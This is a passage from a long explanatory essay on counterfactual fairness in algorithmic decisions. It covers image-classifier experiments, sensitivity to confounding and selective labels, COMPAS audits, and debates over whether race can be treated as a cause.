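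In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission. To see why, suppose the college knows only race and test score, and the highest chance any applicant has is 80%. If that applicant had been of the other race, they might have had any of a range of scores, and counterfactual fairness requires their average chance over those scores to be 80% too. Since nobody's chance exceeds 80%, the chance must be exactly 80% at each of those scores. If every score is possible, everyone of the other race has an 80% chance. The same argument, starting from an applicant of that race, shows that everyone else has an 80% chance too.

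If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, the rule would let it admit people by age but still not by test scores, which is a strange result for a rule meant to make admissions fairer.

The lottery result does not hold if changing race shifts every score by the same amount. The college can then use cut-offs that differ by that amount, as the lender does when it adds 10 to Black applicants' incomes. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant shifts to be rare, probably rightly. But Level 3 models often assume them, as do the simple regressions that CREDO uses for mediators. A lender may therefore get a usable rule only by making a false assumption about how race affects income.

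The broader theorem applies only if the officers agree on which applicants are worth admitting and on how to rank applicants within each group. It doesn't cover an officer who thinks that race must not affect anyone's chances, whatever the consequences. Silva also separates predictions from decisions, since a college could make counterfactually fair predictions of grades and then reserve places for disadvantaged students. Reserving places would help with diversity, but if every applicant had the same predicted grade, the predictions wouldn't help the college choose among them.

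### Image classifiers that ignore sex but use hair length

Jung and colleagues tested whether counterfactual fairness leads to equalized odds in classifiers of real photographs. The protected attribute was sex. The classifiers labelled hair as blond or not in CelebA and faces as smiling or not in LFW, both collections of face photographs.

Their test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF, consist of the edited pairs that passed the human review. The image editor followed instructions such as "turn the woman into a man", and five people judged each result against a list of ten features, including facial hair, jawline, hairline and make-up. A pair needed at least three votes to pass. Five other people then checked the pairs that passed. By majority vote, the edit had changed the apparent sex in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs, and had preserved hair colour and smiles about 96% and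 94% of the time.

Filtering made CelebA-CF less balanced. The judges rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman, so roughly two thirds of the remaining pairs start from a woman.

In the table, counterfactual disparity is the percentage of pairs in which the label changes with apparent sex. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between the sexes in true-positive rate or in false-positive rate, whichever is larger. It is measured on the original test photographs and given in percentage points. Counterfactual pairing penalizes differences between a classifier's outputs for the original and edited pictures, much as the penalty in ImageCFGen does.

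| Training method | CelebA accuracy | CelebA disparity | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW disparity | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26 | 47.10 | 90.85% | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Edited pictures added to training data | 95.41% | 4.65 | 44.71 | 90.34% | 12.15 | 7.86 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53 | 51.01 | 89.77% | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08% | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26% | 7.94 | 1.88 |

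On CelebA, pairing cut the disparity from 10.26 to 2.53, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01. The rise may be due to chance, because the ordinary network's gap had a standard deviation of 5.57 over four training runs. But pairing clearly didn't produce the large fall we would expect if counterfactual fairness ensured equalized odds.

Jung and colleagues blame features like hair length, which differs between the sexes but isn't an effect of the facial features they edited. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so long hair helps a classifier guess that hair is blond. Pairing teaches the classifier to ignore jaws and beards, but each pair has the same hair length, so nothing discourages it from using that. Their theorem limits the gap for a counterfactually fair classifier:

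|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ P(x | Y = y)·d(x).

Here x is the part of the picture that shows the true label, such as the colour of the hair, and the sum runs over its possible values. d(x) is the most that the probability of output y′ can change when only the hair length changes. If the classifier ignores hair length, the right side is zero and so is the gap, but a classifier that uses hair length may or may not have a gap. The theorem also assumes that sex doesn't affect the true label and that hair length is the only such feature.

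The researchers tested the explanation by lengthening or shortening the hair in 160 photographs. This changed the label in 15.3% of cases for the ordinary network and 20.4% after pairing, a difference of only about eight photographs. An artificial dataset gave stronger evidence, because the researchers could control how often two kinds of image distortion occurred together. One distortion represented sex and the other hair length. As the association between them grew, pairing still reduced counterfactual disparity but failed to control the equalized-odds gap.

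The proposed remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses an ordinary network as the teacher because such a network relies less on hair length than one trained with pairing.

1. Run the teacher on the original and edited pictures and average its two outputs.
2. Train a new network to match that average on both pictures, as well as to predict the correct label.
3. Add the pairing penalty.

On CelebA, this reduced the gap to 13.23 and kept the disparity at 4.44, but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Removing the pairing penalty hardly changed the CelebA results (a gap of 14.11 and a disparity of 4.31), so the averaged teacher produced most of the effect there. Hair length probably isn't the whole explanation, because changing it still altered 10.9% of labels, a modest fall from 15.3% for the ordinary network, while the gap shrank by almost three quarters.

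In Jung and colleagues' results on CelebA, one method designed for group fairness reduced counterfactual disparity from 10.26 to 4.61 and the gap from 47.10 to 19.00. The method makes the network's internal features similar for both sexes. It used no counterfactual pictures and was slightly more accurate than distillation. Jung and colleagues report that group-fairness methods had little effect on counterfactual disparity, which is roughly true on LFW but not for this method on CelebA. A developer who wants both kinds of fairness should try such a method first.

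The result also depends on assuming that sex doesn't affect hair length. If women wear their hair long because of social expectations, hair length is an effect of sex, and a full counterfactual would change it too. A classifier that relied on hair length would then fail counterfactual fairness as well as equalized odds. The same question arises for skin colour and hair texture. ImageCFGen's edits change skin and hair colour, so a classifier retrained on the edited images could learn to ignore both and still treat groups differently because of hair texture.

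## What happens when the causal model is wrong

Jung and colleagues had to assume that sex doesn't affect hair length to describe their classifiers as counterfactually fair. Every method that tries to remove more than the direct effect needs similar assumptions. A false causal model can be harder to detect than a false zero-effect prior. The prior may lower accuracy, as CREDO's tests with wrong slopes suggested, but a false causal model can fit the records perfectly.

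### What each constraint requires

An effect is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. A lender has to make more assumptions to remove more of race's influence.

| Effect | What the lender needs |
|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | The scoring model, and data in which every race occurs with every combination of the other inputs |
| Natural direct and total effects | Also the list of mediators, the equations that link them to race, and no hidden common causes of race and a mediator |
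| Individual counterfactuals | The true equation for every variable that race affects, including how background factors enter it |

The list of mediators has to come from outside the data because, as Kancheti and colleagues explain, graphs with different mediators can fit the same training data but imply different effects.

The lender needs a graph to measure a natural direct effect, but not to remove it. If changing only the race field never changes the score, the natural direct effect is zero in every graph. A wrong graph is therefore mainly a risk for lenders that try to remove indirect effects, total effects or differences between a person and their counterfactual self.

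### Two models and one patient

Even a perfect experiment can't show what would have happened to one person under a different treatment. In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) imagines a randomized trial in which patients receive a dose between 0 and 10. Average health is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, and individual results follow a bell curve around the average. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. We can't determine from the trial what she would have scored at a dose of 6.

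- In one model, a patient's result is the average for the dose plus a personal noise term. Alice would still have been 2.8 below average, with a score of 6.9.
- In the other, the noise term changes sign at doses above 5. Alice would have been 2.8 above average, with a score of 12.6.

A bell curve is symmetrical, so flipping the sign leaves the distribution of results at each dose unchanged. Both models fit the trial exactly, however many patients it has. De Lara concludes that the analyst has to choose between them by assumption, and proposes a way to state that choice separately from the parts of the model that data can test.

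The two equations for Black applicants' incomes compared earlier, M = 40 + U and M = 40 − U, pose the same problem. If a lender assumes the plus sign when the minus sign is correct, race has no average effect on the lender's counterfactually fair score, but it still changes the score by 0.2 for the applicant who earns 45. Few people would believe the minus sign, but a partial reshuffling of people's positions within their group, as in Silva's counterexample, is more plausible and can't be checked either.

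### Why records can't settle unresolved discrimination

The theorem of Kilbertus and colleagues, mentioned at the start, is about whole populations rather than individuals. A score shows unresolved discrimination if race affects it along a path with no accepted, or "resolving", variable. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the joint distribution of race, inputs, outcome and score is not enough, in general, to determine whether this is happening. Their proof gives two causal models that produce identical data but differ in whether the score shows unresolved discrimination.

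In a lending version of this example, A is race, coded +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y is +1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. X₁ and X₂ are fields on the loan application, and everyone accepts X₁ as a fair reason for a difference in lending decisions.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Depends only on X₁, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2X₁)) | Depends only on race: 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other |
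| X₁ | Bell curve centred on A + 1 or A − 1, with odds that depend on race | A + X₂ |
| X₂ | X₁ − A | Bell curve centred on Y |

In both models, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay, and the fields have the same distribution. The best prediction is also the same. For example, an applicant with X₁ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of repaying in either model.

In model 1, the best predictor needs only X₁, the accepted field, so all of race's influence passes through that field. In model 2, X₁ adds nothing once race and X₂ are known, so the best predictor adds race to X₂ and shows unresolved discrimination. An auditor with every record and every score could not distinguish the two models.

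However, X₁ always equals A + X₂ in model 2, so a lender in that model could produce the same scores by reading X₁ from the form. Those scores would show no unresolved discrimination under the definition. The theorem is therefore a stronger warning to outside auditors than to a lender that can inspect its own formula.

The two models also match only because their numbers balance exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that without such coincidences, data can sometimes distinguish between the models, but they reply that exact balances arise naturally when someone designs a predictor. For instance, the score that cancels the effect of postcode is designed to produce an exact balance.

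### Hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make a lender subtract the wrong amount. In the loan model, each point on the postcode index raises income by 0.5, and race lowers income by 5 at a given postcode. Suppose an unrecorded advantage, such as good contacts, is equally common in both groups and helps people live in wealthier areas and earn more. If the noise terms for postcode and income have equal spreads and this advantage gives them a correlation of 0.3, a regression of income on postcode and race will estimate the two effects as 0.8 and −2 instead of 0.5 and −5.

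A lender that wants to cancel only the effect of postcode would then subtract 0.8 points for each index point instead of 0.5. Moving an applicant to a postcode 10 points wealthier would lower their score by 3 points. But a lender that wants to cancel the whole effect of race on income would still do so correctly, because 0.8 × 10 + 2 equals the correct total of 10.

The correction doesn't bring the total effect to zero when the hidden cause is also linked to race. In the earlier example where region affected both, U averaged −2.5 among Black applicants and zero among white applicants. The lender would estimate race's effect on income as −12.5 instead of −10, add 0.25 to Black applicants' scores instead of 0.2, and leave a total effect of +0.05.

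Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) measure how much a hidden common cause could undermine counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. In their causal model of the law-school data, race affects both grades and test scores, and grades affect test scores.

1. They fit this model on the assumption that the noise terms for grades and test scores are unrelated, and train a counterfactually fair predictor on what remains after subtracting the model's predictions.
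2. They choose a correlation between the noise terms and refit the equations with it.
3. They use the refitted equations to calculate the grades and test scores each student would have had with a different race.
4. They give these to the original predictor and average the squared changes in its predictions.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 for different correlations shows how quickly fairness declines. A lender could also start with the most unfairness it would tolerate, find the correlation that produces it, and ask experts whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

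In the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. The researchers suspect that the jump comes from a slightly wrong model and the final climb from numerical instability. They found the same pattern in a similar test on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, which predicted health from three measures of satisfaction at work. In both datasets, unfairness stayed below that of an ordinary model and a model without race at every correlation.

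This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers measured the ordinary models differently. Those models' "unfairness" is the squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's for the same actual people. A model could score badly merely by using legitimate information that the fair predictor discards.

The hidden causes were also of a milder kind, linking grades to test scores or one satisfaction measure to another, but not race to any of them. As the loan example shows, such causes don't distort the total effect when the equations are linear. The experiments used nonlinear equations, so some distortion was possible, but a hidden cause linked to race would be a harder test.

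*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) takes a related approach. It derives upper and lower limits for the direct, indirect and spurious effects, given an assumed strength of hidden confounding, and uses them to train a more robust predictor. (A spurious effect is an association that arises because race and the score share causes.)

### When lenders see repayment only for approved applicants

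Lenders usually see repayment outcomes only for the loans they approve. This selective labels problem can distort the causal model as well as the outcome data.

Suppose that, in the income model where U is −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, the lender has always approved only people who earn at least 45. Its white borrowers earn 50 or 60, averaging 55, and its Black borrowers all earn 50. Race therefore appears to lower income by 5 when it actually lowers it by 10. If the lender relied on these borrowers' records, it would add 0.1 to Black applicants' scores instead of 0.2, and half of the total effect would remain.

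The records also don't show how unusual the Black borrowers are. Each has the highest possible U and would have earned 60 if white. But a Black borrower who earns 50 looks average in the approved group, so the model assigns them the average white borrower's income of 55.

*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* gives the example of a law school applicant whose disability halves the hours they can study. Someone who earns good grades despite this is probably exceptional, but the usual causal models would treat them as an average applicant without the disability.

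Those models assume ignorability, which in lending means that white borrowers, had they been Black, would on average have looked like the actual Black borrowers. A randomized trial guarantees the equivalent for its treatment groups, but a bank's approval process doesn't. The paper lists three defences of the assumption: the data cover everyone, selection doesn't depend on the relevant variables, or the effects of selection happen to balance exactly. A lender that selects by income can't use the first two and would struggle to argue for the third.

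The data can sometimes refute the assumption that ignorability holds among borrowers. If ignorability holds among all applicants, it can also hold among borrowers only if no profile within a group has a chance of approval above a threshold, which depends on the group's share of applicants and of borrowers. In this example, half of all applicants but a third of borrowers are Black, so the threshold for Black applicants is 50%. A Black applicant who earns 50 is certain to be approved, so ignorability fails among borrowers. Any lender with a fixed cut-off and unequal approval rates between groups would also fail this test.

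The paper applies its formal argument to birth sex, which is close to random in the general population. It leaves out race because ignorability seems doubtful for race even before selection. The paper argues that when ignorability fails, a model that still assumes ignorability will produce only demographic parity among the selected people.

A lender should use all applications, not only the approved ones, to estimate how race affects income, since it also has the refused applicants' forms. This corrects part of the selection bias, but the data still leave out people who never applied and can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The data can even make past refusals seem justified. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes a similar loop in policing: when officers stop one group more often, they collect data that appear to support stopping it.

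Bad data is also a problem for fairness measures that don't rely on causal models. Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, tested the common parity measures on 14 standard datasets with three kinds of classifier, and found that even minor biases in the data could make the assessments unreliable.

### Ranges instead of single estimates

If many values of an effect are consistent with the data, an auditor can report a range. Rho and colleagues do this in three stages. First, an algorithm searches for causal graphs that could have produced the data, allowing for hidden common causes. The researchers then discard graphs that contradict basic knowledge, such as one in which a criminal charge affects someone's age. Finally, a sampling procedure generates thousands of sets of equations that fit the data and calculates the effect under each. The middle 95% of the results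 form the reported range.

In a simulation with 50,000 records, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The researchers then applied the method to COMPAS, counting a risk score above 5 out of 10 as high. The table gives effects on the chance of a high score, in percentage points.

| Attribute | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
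| Race (African American or other) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 | 25.4 |
| Age (over or under 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 | −20.2 |
| Sex (male or female) | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 | 6.3 |

For age, the direct effect is that of becoming younger, while the other columns show the effect of being older.

Most of these intervals are too wide to be useful. The direct effect of age could be trivial or enormous, and the spurious effects of age and sex could be positive or negative. The intervals for narrower groups are also wide, but some exclude zero. Changing a woman with few prior offences and a minor charge into a man raised her chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. For a woman with more prior offences and a serious charge, the same change lowered it by 2 to 41 percentage points. Sex therefore mattered for these women even though its average indirect effect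 might be zero.

The algorithm and the researchers' assumptions produced a graph with no causal path from race to the COMPAS score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by construction, COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair, and the whole gap of 25.4 points is attributed to the spurious effect. The race result looks precise only because the spurious effect is calculated as if the graph were correct, so its narrow interval reflects little more than sampling error.

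Plečko and Bareinboim, whose results on the same program appeared earlier, drew a different graph and found both a direct and an indirect effect. Rho and colleagues accept that another search algorithm could have produced a different graph. They argue that the spurious gap should still count as unfair, because the program may discriminate through hidden causes such as postcode.

The 95% figure also needs some caution. When two sets of equations fit the data equally well, their relative weights depend on the procedure's starting assumptions, not on the data. The researchers suggest approximating the worst case with the lowest and highest sampled values, which would make the intervals wider still.

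### Checking many graphs

In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2025), Valério, Zerva and colleagues vary the causal graph. They resample the data up to 100 times, run a search algorithm on each sample, and list every graph the result allows. They then fit equations to each graph, calculate each person's counterfactual, and count how many decisions change.

The first experiment used artificial data with a protected attribute and two other variables, X₁ and X₂. The classifiers took only X₁ and X₂ as inputs. The table shows the share of a logistic regression's negative decisions that would become positive if the protected attribute changed from 0 to 1.

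| What the auditor assumes | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| The attribute comes before X₁ and X₂ | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| The attribute doesn't affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| The attribute doesn't affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

With no assumptions, the audit can't distinguish a fair classifier from a very unfair one. Knowing only that the attribute comes first in the causal order is enough to show serious unfairness, which is encouraging for race and sex because they precede income and criminal records. But wrongly forbidding one arrow, from the attribute to X₁, makes the same classifier look almost perfectly fair, with a narrow interval. A narrow interval means that the graphs give similar results, which can happen because they all contain the same error.

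Valério and colleagues also measure how much the graphs disagree, on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that a rise after adding an assumption means the data don't support it, but this is an unreliable guide. On the Adult data, disagreement rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when they added the sensible assumption that sex, race, age and native country come before education and work. They attribute the rise to the algorithm having previously assigned high confidence to unrealistic arrows. The same assumption changed the result for classifiers that didn't use sex from an uncertain "fair" to a confident "unfair to women".

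Researchers trained new classifiers on the COMPAS data to predict re-offending without using race. Once they assumed that race, age and sex come first in the causal order, changing white defendants' race to African American turned 26% to 42% of the "will not re-offend" predictions into "will re-offend", depending on the classifier. The widest interval was only 24.5% to 29.1%.

One study finds that race has no causal effect on COMPAS scores, while another finds that race strongly affects classifiers trained on much the same records. The studies examine different classifiers, but their treatment of hidden causes probably matters more. Valério and colleagues assume there are none, so once race is placed first in the causal order, any link between race and prior convictions must be an effect of race. Rho and colleagues allow hidden causes and attribute the entire racial gap to them. An auditor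 should run the analysis with and without hidden causes, because a verdict of "fair" that depends on either assumption needs evidence for that assumption.

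## Whether race can be treated as a cause

All the causal graphs so far have arrows leading out of race, and the disputes have been about where they lead. Some statisticians and philosophers think race doesn't belong in such a graph, either because nobody can manipulate it or because it partly consists of the things the graph treats as its effects. If they are right, the lender can't fix its causal model by collecting better data.

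### The manipulation objection

The statistician Paul Holland made the older objection in 1986, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". It has three premises.

1. A cause must be something that could be a treatment in an experiment.
2. A treatment is something that one and the same person could either receive or not receive.
3. A person can't have a different race and still be the same unit of study.

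*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) quotes Holland's conclusion that claims that an attribute causes something are really claims about association. On this view, a lender can say that Black applicants score 16 points lower on average, but not that race lowers their scores by 16 points.

Pearl and others reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone can carry out the experiment. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of smoking. No ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but we know what the experiment would look like. Weinberger also thinks what matters is whether race can vary while other facts about the person stay the same, not whether someone of a different race would still be the same person. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them,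 we couldn't tell an effect of race from a mere association.

Another difficulty is that "changing race" can mean several different interventions. An experimenter might change how a person looks or how others see them, or imagine them in a society without racial disparities. In the loan model with postcode and income, the Black applicant's score depends on which change we mean.

| What changes | Postcode index | Income | Score |
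|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 40 | 46 |
| Only the race entry on the form | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Race, and its effect on income, but not the postcode | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Race, and everything it affects | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| Society: the applicant is still Black, but race no longer affects postcode or income | 60 | 50 | 58 |

Woodward (2026) argues in *Race as a Cause* that causal claims about a property nobody can manipulate are often ambiguous, and that clearer causal claims can often replace them. This seems right for the loan model, where "the effect of race on the score" is ambiguous until the lender picks a row. Holland's objection doesn't apply to the row where only the form changes, because anyone can type a different entry. The third and fourth rows, where the applicant's race itself changes, still need an account of how it could have been different.

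### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the debate about whether race can be manipulated misses the real problem, because the practical obstacles have workarounds. In a 1984 comedy sketch, for example, Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea that such a disguise changes a person's race and nothing else.

Constructivists hold that race is a social category, not a biological trait. Slavery, colonization, segregation and immigration law created racial categories and made skin colour a sign of them. An experiment that treats race as skin colour therefore confuses a sign of race with race itself.

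*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this view to causal graphs. These graphs assume modularity, meaning that each causal relation can change without altering the others.

1. A graph with an arrow from race to postcode treats them as separate things.
2. But patterns such as where people live are part of what race is as a social category.
3. Changing those patterns changes the category, and so may change how it affects everything else.
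4. The direct and indirect effects of race therefore can't be separated in the way the graph requires.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is Catholicism. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, so it would be odd to call them its effects. If all Catholics replaced Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, we could hardly assume that "being Catholic" would still influence the rest of their lives in the same way. They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions case. Mathematics departments attract more men, and people associate mathematics with men, so the choice of department is part of what sex means socially.

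They also argue that discrimination by race is worse than discrimination by earlobe shape because it adds to a wider pattern of disadvantage. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but earlobes don't affect where people live, what they study or how others treat them. Race does affect these things, and a causal graph lists them as indirect effects. The direct effect of race is thus seriously wrong because of the patterns that the graph treats as separate from it.

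### Changing race but not postcode

The third row of the table is a good test of this argument. The applicant becomes white, the postcode index stays at 50, income rises to 45, and the score rises to 55. The comparison is easy to make statistically, because some white people live in such postcodes and the lender can see what they earn.

A constructivist can reply that two applicants with the same postcode can be in different housing situations. The Black applicant may live there because landlords elsewhere turned them away, while the white applicant may have wanted a cheap house near work. Holding the postcode fixed leaves this difference out of the "effect of race", although it is part of what being Black means in a segregated city.

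The objection is strongest against predictions about a changed society. Suppose segregation ended and race no longer affected postcode. In the graph, race would still lower income by 5 at any given postcode, so the Black applicant's predicted income would be 45 and predicted score 53. But that pay gap may depend partly on beliefs that segregation helps to sustain. If so, the gap could shrink too, and the predicted score would be too low.

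The objection is weaker when applied to one applicant at a time. A Black applicant who moves to a wealthy postcode is still Black, and the move leaves the city as segregated as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that it is easy to imagine individual exceptions, such as a Catholic who rejects the pope's authority. They reply that a causal graph is supposed to describe general relations in society, and that the exceptions don't change what the category means.

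A lender that wants to remove race's present influence only needs the causal relations to hold in present society. But it still has to decide whether to count living in a poor postcode as part of being Black or as something separate, because the graph doesn't determine this.

### Perceived race and audit studies

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the perception of race instead of race itself. The decision-maker then receives the treatment at the moment they perceive the applicant's race, so researchers can treat what came earlier, such as the applicant's schooling, as background.

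In a well-known audit study from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or white, and found different callback rates. They chose the names from birth records and a survey. Weinberger notes that they left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents didn't perceive them that way. Kusner and colleagues interpret such experiments as interventions on the perception of race, which they treat as one aspect of race, and see no conflict with calling race a cause.

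This answers Holland's objection for one effect, since anyone can change the name on an application. But as Weinberger points out, what an employer perceives today can't have caused the applicant's existing qualifications. So a lender can use this approach to estimate a direct effect of race, but not a total effect.

In a later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that perceiving race isn't a separate event either. They cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records, and one in which a push seemed more violent when the person pushing was Black.

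They illustrate the point with an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. The anthropologist shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. Some viewers see her with a pointed hat and warts, and others see her without them. The first group sees a witch casting a spell, while the second sees a woman talking to herself and waving a branch. The two groups see different acts, not the same act performed by different kinds of people.

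Suppose a Black-sounding name on a loan application makes the loan officer assume that the applicant has little in savings. If an auditor states the savings on every form, the officer no longer has to guess, and the racial gap shrinks. The auditor has removed either a source of error or part of the effect of perceived race.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the choice depends on what race is and what fair treatment requires, and that researchers should state their views on both. They don't think tests of discrimination are impossible. The choice can matter a great deal in practice. Two of the language model studies described earlier reached different results on mortgage approvals, possibly because only one included credit scores.

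Weinberger defends audit studies by treating names as signals. In an example he takes from Kohler-Hausmann, Royals in an imaginary society wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Although the capes don't explain why Royals have a higher status, giving a cape and stick to a commoner is a good way to find out whether passers-by treat Royals differently. Similarly, nobody can turn a forged painting into an authentic one, but a researcher can list an authentic painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. So a social category can have effects that we can test by changing its signals.

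Researchers can also block the signal instead of changing it. A 2006 study compared traffic stops by day with stops at night, assuming that police can't see a driver's race in the dark. One of the mortgage studies used much the same design when it withheld race from a language model and then disclosed it.

Weinberger concedes that this approach fails when there are too many signals to change. A group of academics restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have had him smile less. But if audiences interpret every gesture differently for men and women, there is no clear limit to what the test would have to change.

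A loan form with a dozen fields is at the easy end of this range, while an interview or a letter in the applicant's own words is much closer to the disputed cases.

### Race as a bundle of components

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is a social construct but draw the opposite conclusion from Kohler-Hausmann. They describe race as a bundle of elements, some of which can change even though the whole can't. Researchers can therefore expose people to a racial cue, such as a name, or compare members of the same group who differ in one changeable element. A study of lending could, for example, compare Black applicants from different neighbourhoods.

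The proposal answers Holland's objection for each element that can change. It also responds to the criticism, reported in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), that perceived race doesn't capture the many dimensions of race. But Weinberger objects that the proposal doesn't explain which elements belong in the bundle or how they are related. In an audit study, the name matters because the employer infers the applicant's race from it, so the name is a proxy for race rather than a part of it.

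The effects of the elements also may not add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose a lender's only use of race or postcode is to deduct 4 points from the scores of Black applicants in poor postcodes. For a white applicant in a wealthy postcode, changing only the race entry or only the postcode makes no difference, but changing both lowers the score by 4 points. Two studies that each changed one element for such applicants would both miss the discrimination.

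A related strategy is to intervene on proxies for race. The procedure described earlier for cancelling the effect of postcode uses the intervention do(P = p), which avoids the manipulation objection because nobody has to imagine changing anyone's race. But someone still has to decide which variables count as proxies. Tschantz warns that there are so many ways to measure the association between a feature and a protected attribute that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag features that are only weakly associated with the attribute. To choose sensibly, the auditor needs some account of what race is, which is what the constructivists asked for.

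### Causal models as useful approximations

In *Position*, Loftus (2024), one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, defends causal models as tools that should be judged by whether they are useful for a particular purpose. Classical mechanics, for instance, is false but good enough for software that steers a car. In a discrimination case, the parties may disagree only about the strength of one causal path, so errors elsewhere in the graph may not matter.

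Loftus also proposes checking whether an objection to causal models would rule out an ordinary predictive model with the same variables. A single column for race is a crude measure of a complicated category, but demographic parity and ordinary regression use the same column, so anyone who rejects causal models for that reason should reject those too. Loftus accepts that the manipulation objection is a reasonable criticism specific to causal models, and sees good criticism as a reason to adapt them.

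This is a fair reply to critics who expect a perfect model, but we also need a way to test whether a model is useful. Loftus recognizes the danger of choosing tools that only appear to work. A lender can test a claim about the direct effect by rerunning its model, but not a claim about what one applicant would have earned as a white person, because very different answers can fit all possible data, as the income equations with U and −U showed. Calling such a counterfactual a useful approximation doesn't help much if nobody can measure its error.

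### What survives for a classifier

The direct effect of the race field survives both objections. Tschantz notes that when someone sets all of a model's inputs, intervening and observing give the same result:

P(Ŷ = y | do(X = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x).

Here X stands for all the fields on the form, so anyone who can run the model can find the effect of changing the race entry while the applicant's race stays the same. Modularity also holds, because editing one field changes neither the other fields nor the model's weights. The statement that the lender's formula deducts 4 points for the entry "Black" is true regardless of what race is, and a requirement that the deduction be zero is equally clear.

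A face classifier's response to a change in skin colour is also well defined, provided that the edit changes nothing else in the image. But this is an effect of skin colour, and calling it the effect of race would repeat the mistake that Kohler-Hausmann describes.

The total effect of 16 points and the applicant's counterfactual score of 62 are more vulnerable. Both objections apply to them because they depend on equations in which race causes postcode and income. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) asks what is being manipulated in such counterfactuals, and which imagined worlds are similar enough to the real one. The lender has to answer both questions before choosing between the 55 and the 62 in the table.

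Some of the formulas could still be used without their causal interpretation. In the simpler income model, the counterfactually fair score 1 + 0.02U depends on how far an applicant's income is above or below the average for their racial group. A lender could adopt it as a rule for comparing people with others in their group, without claiming to know what they would have earned as members of another. But the lender would then need a moral argument for comparing people within groups, because it could no longer say that each applicant gets the score they would have had if their race had been different.

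Whether the direct effect measures discrimination is still disputed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), an academic blog post, describes the constructivist objection to switching race on and off while holding other variables fixed. On this view, Pearl was wrong to rely on the court's question about an employee of a different race with "everything else" the same, because the question reduces race to physical appearance. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an act and judges it. If so, measuring an effect cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of fair treatment.

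Weinberger replies that the law needs causal tests. An employer may be free to reject someone out of dislike but not because of their race, and telling these apart requires asking what would have happened to an applicant of another race. A claim of racial discrimination is much weaker if the applicant would have been treated the same whatever their race. This is a good reason to keep the test, but it doesn't show that the test detects every kind of discrimination.

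If a lender redlines by postcode and has no race field, race has zero direct effect on its decisions. For the lender that cancels the total effect in the loan model, race has a direct effect of 12 points in favour of Black applicants. If discrimination is the direct effect, only the second lender discriminates. Someone who judges lenders by whether they add to racial disadvantage would probably say only the first does.

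## The data on race that the method needs, and what lending law allows

A lender that adds 12 points to Black applicants' scores has to know which applicants are Black, but the law bars most US lenders from asking. Even methods that produce a model that doesn't take race as an input usually need applicants' race during training.

| Method | Race needed for training | Race needed to score a new applicant |
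|---|---|---|
| Deleting the race field | No | No |
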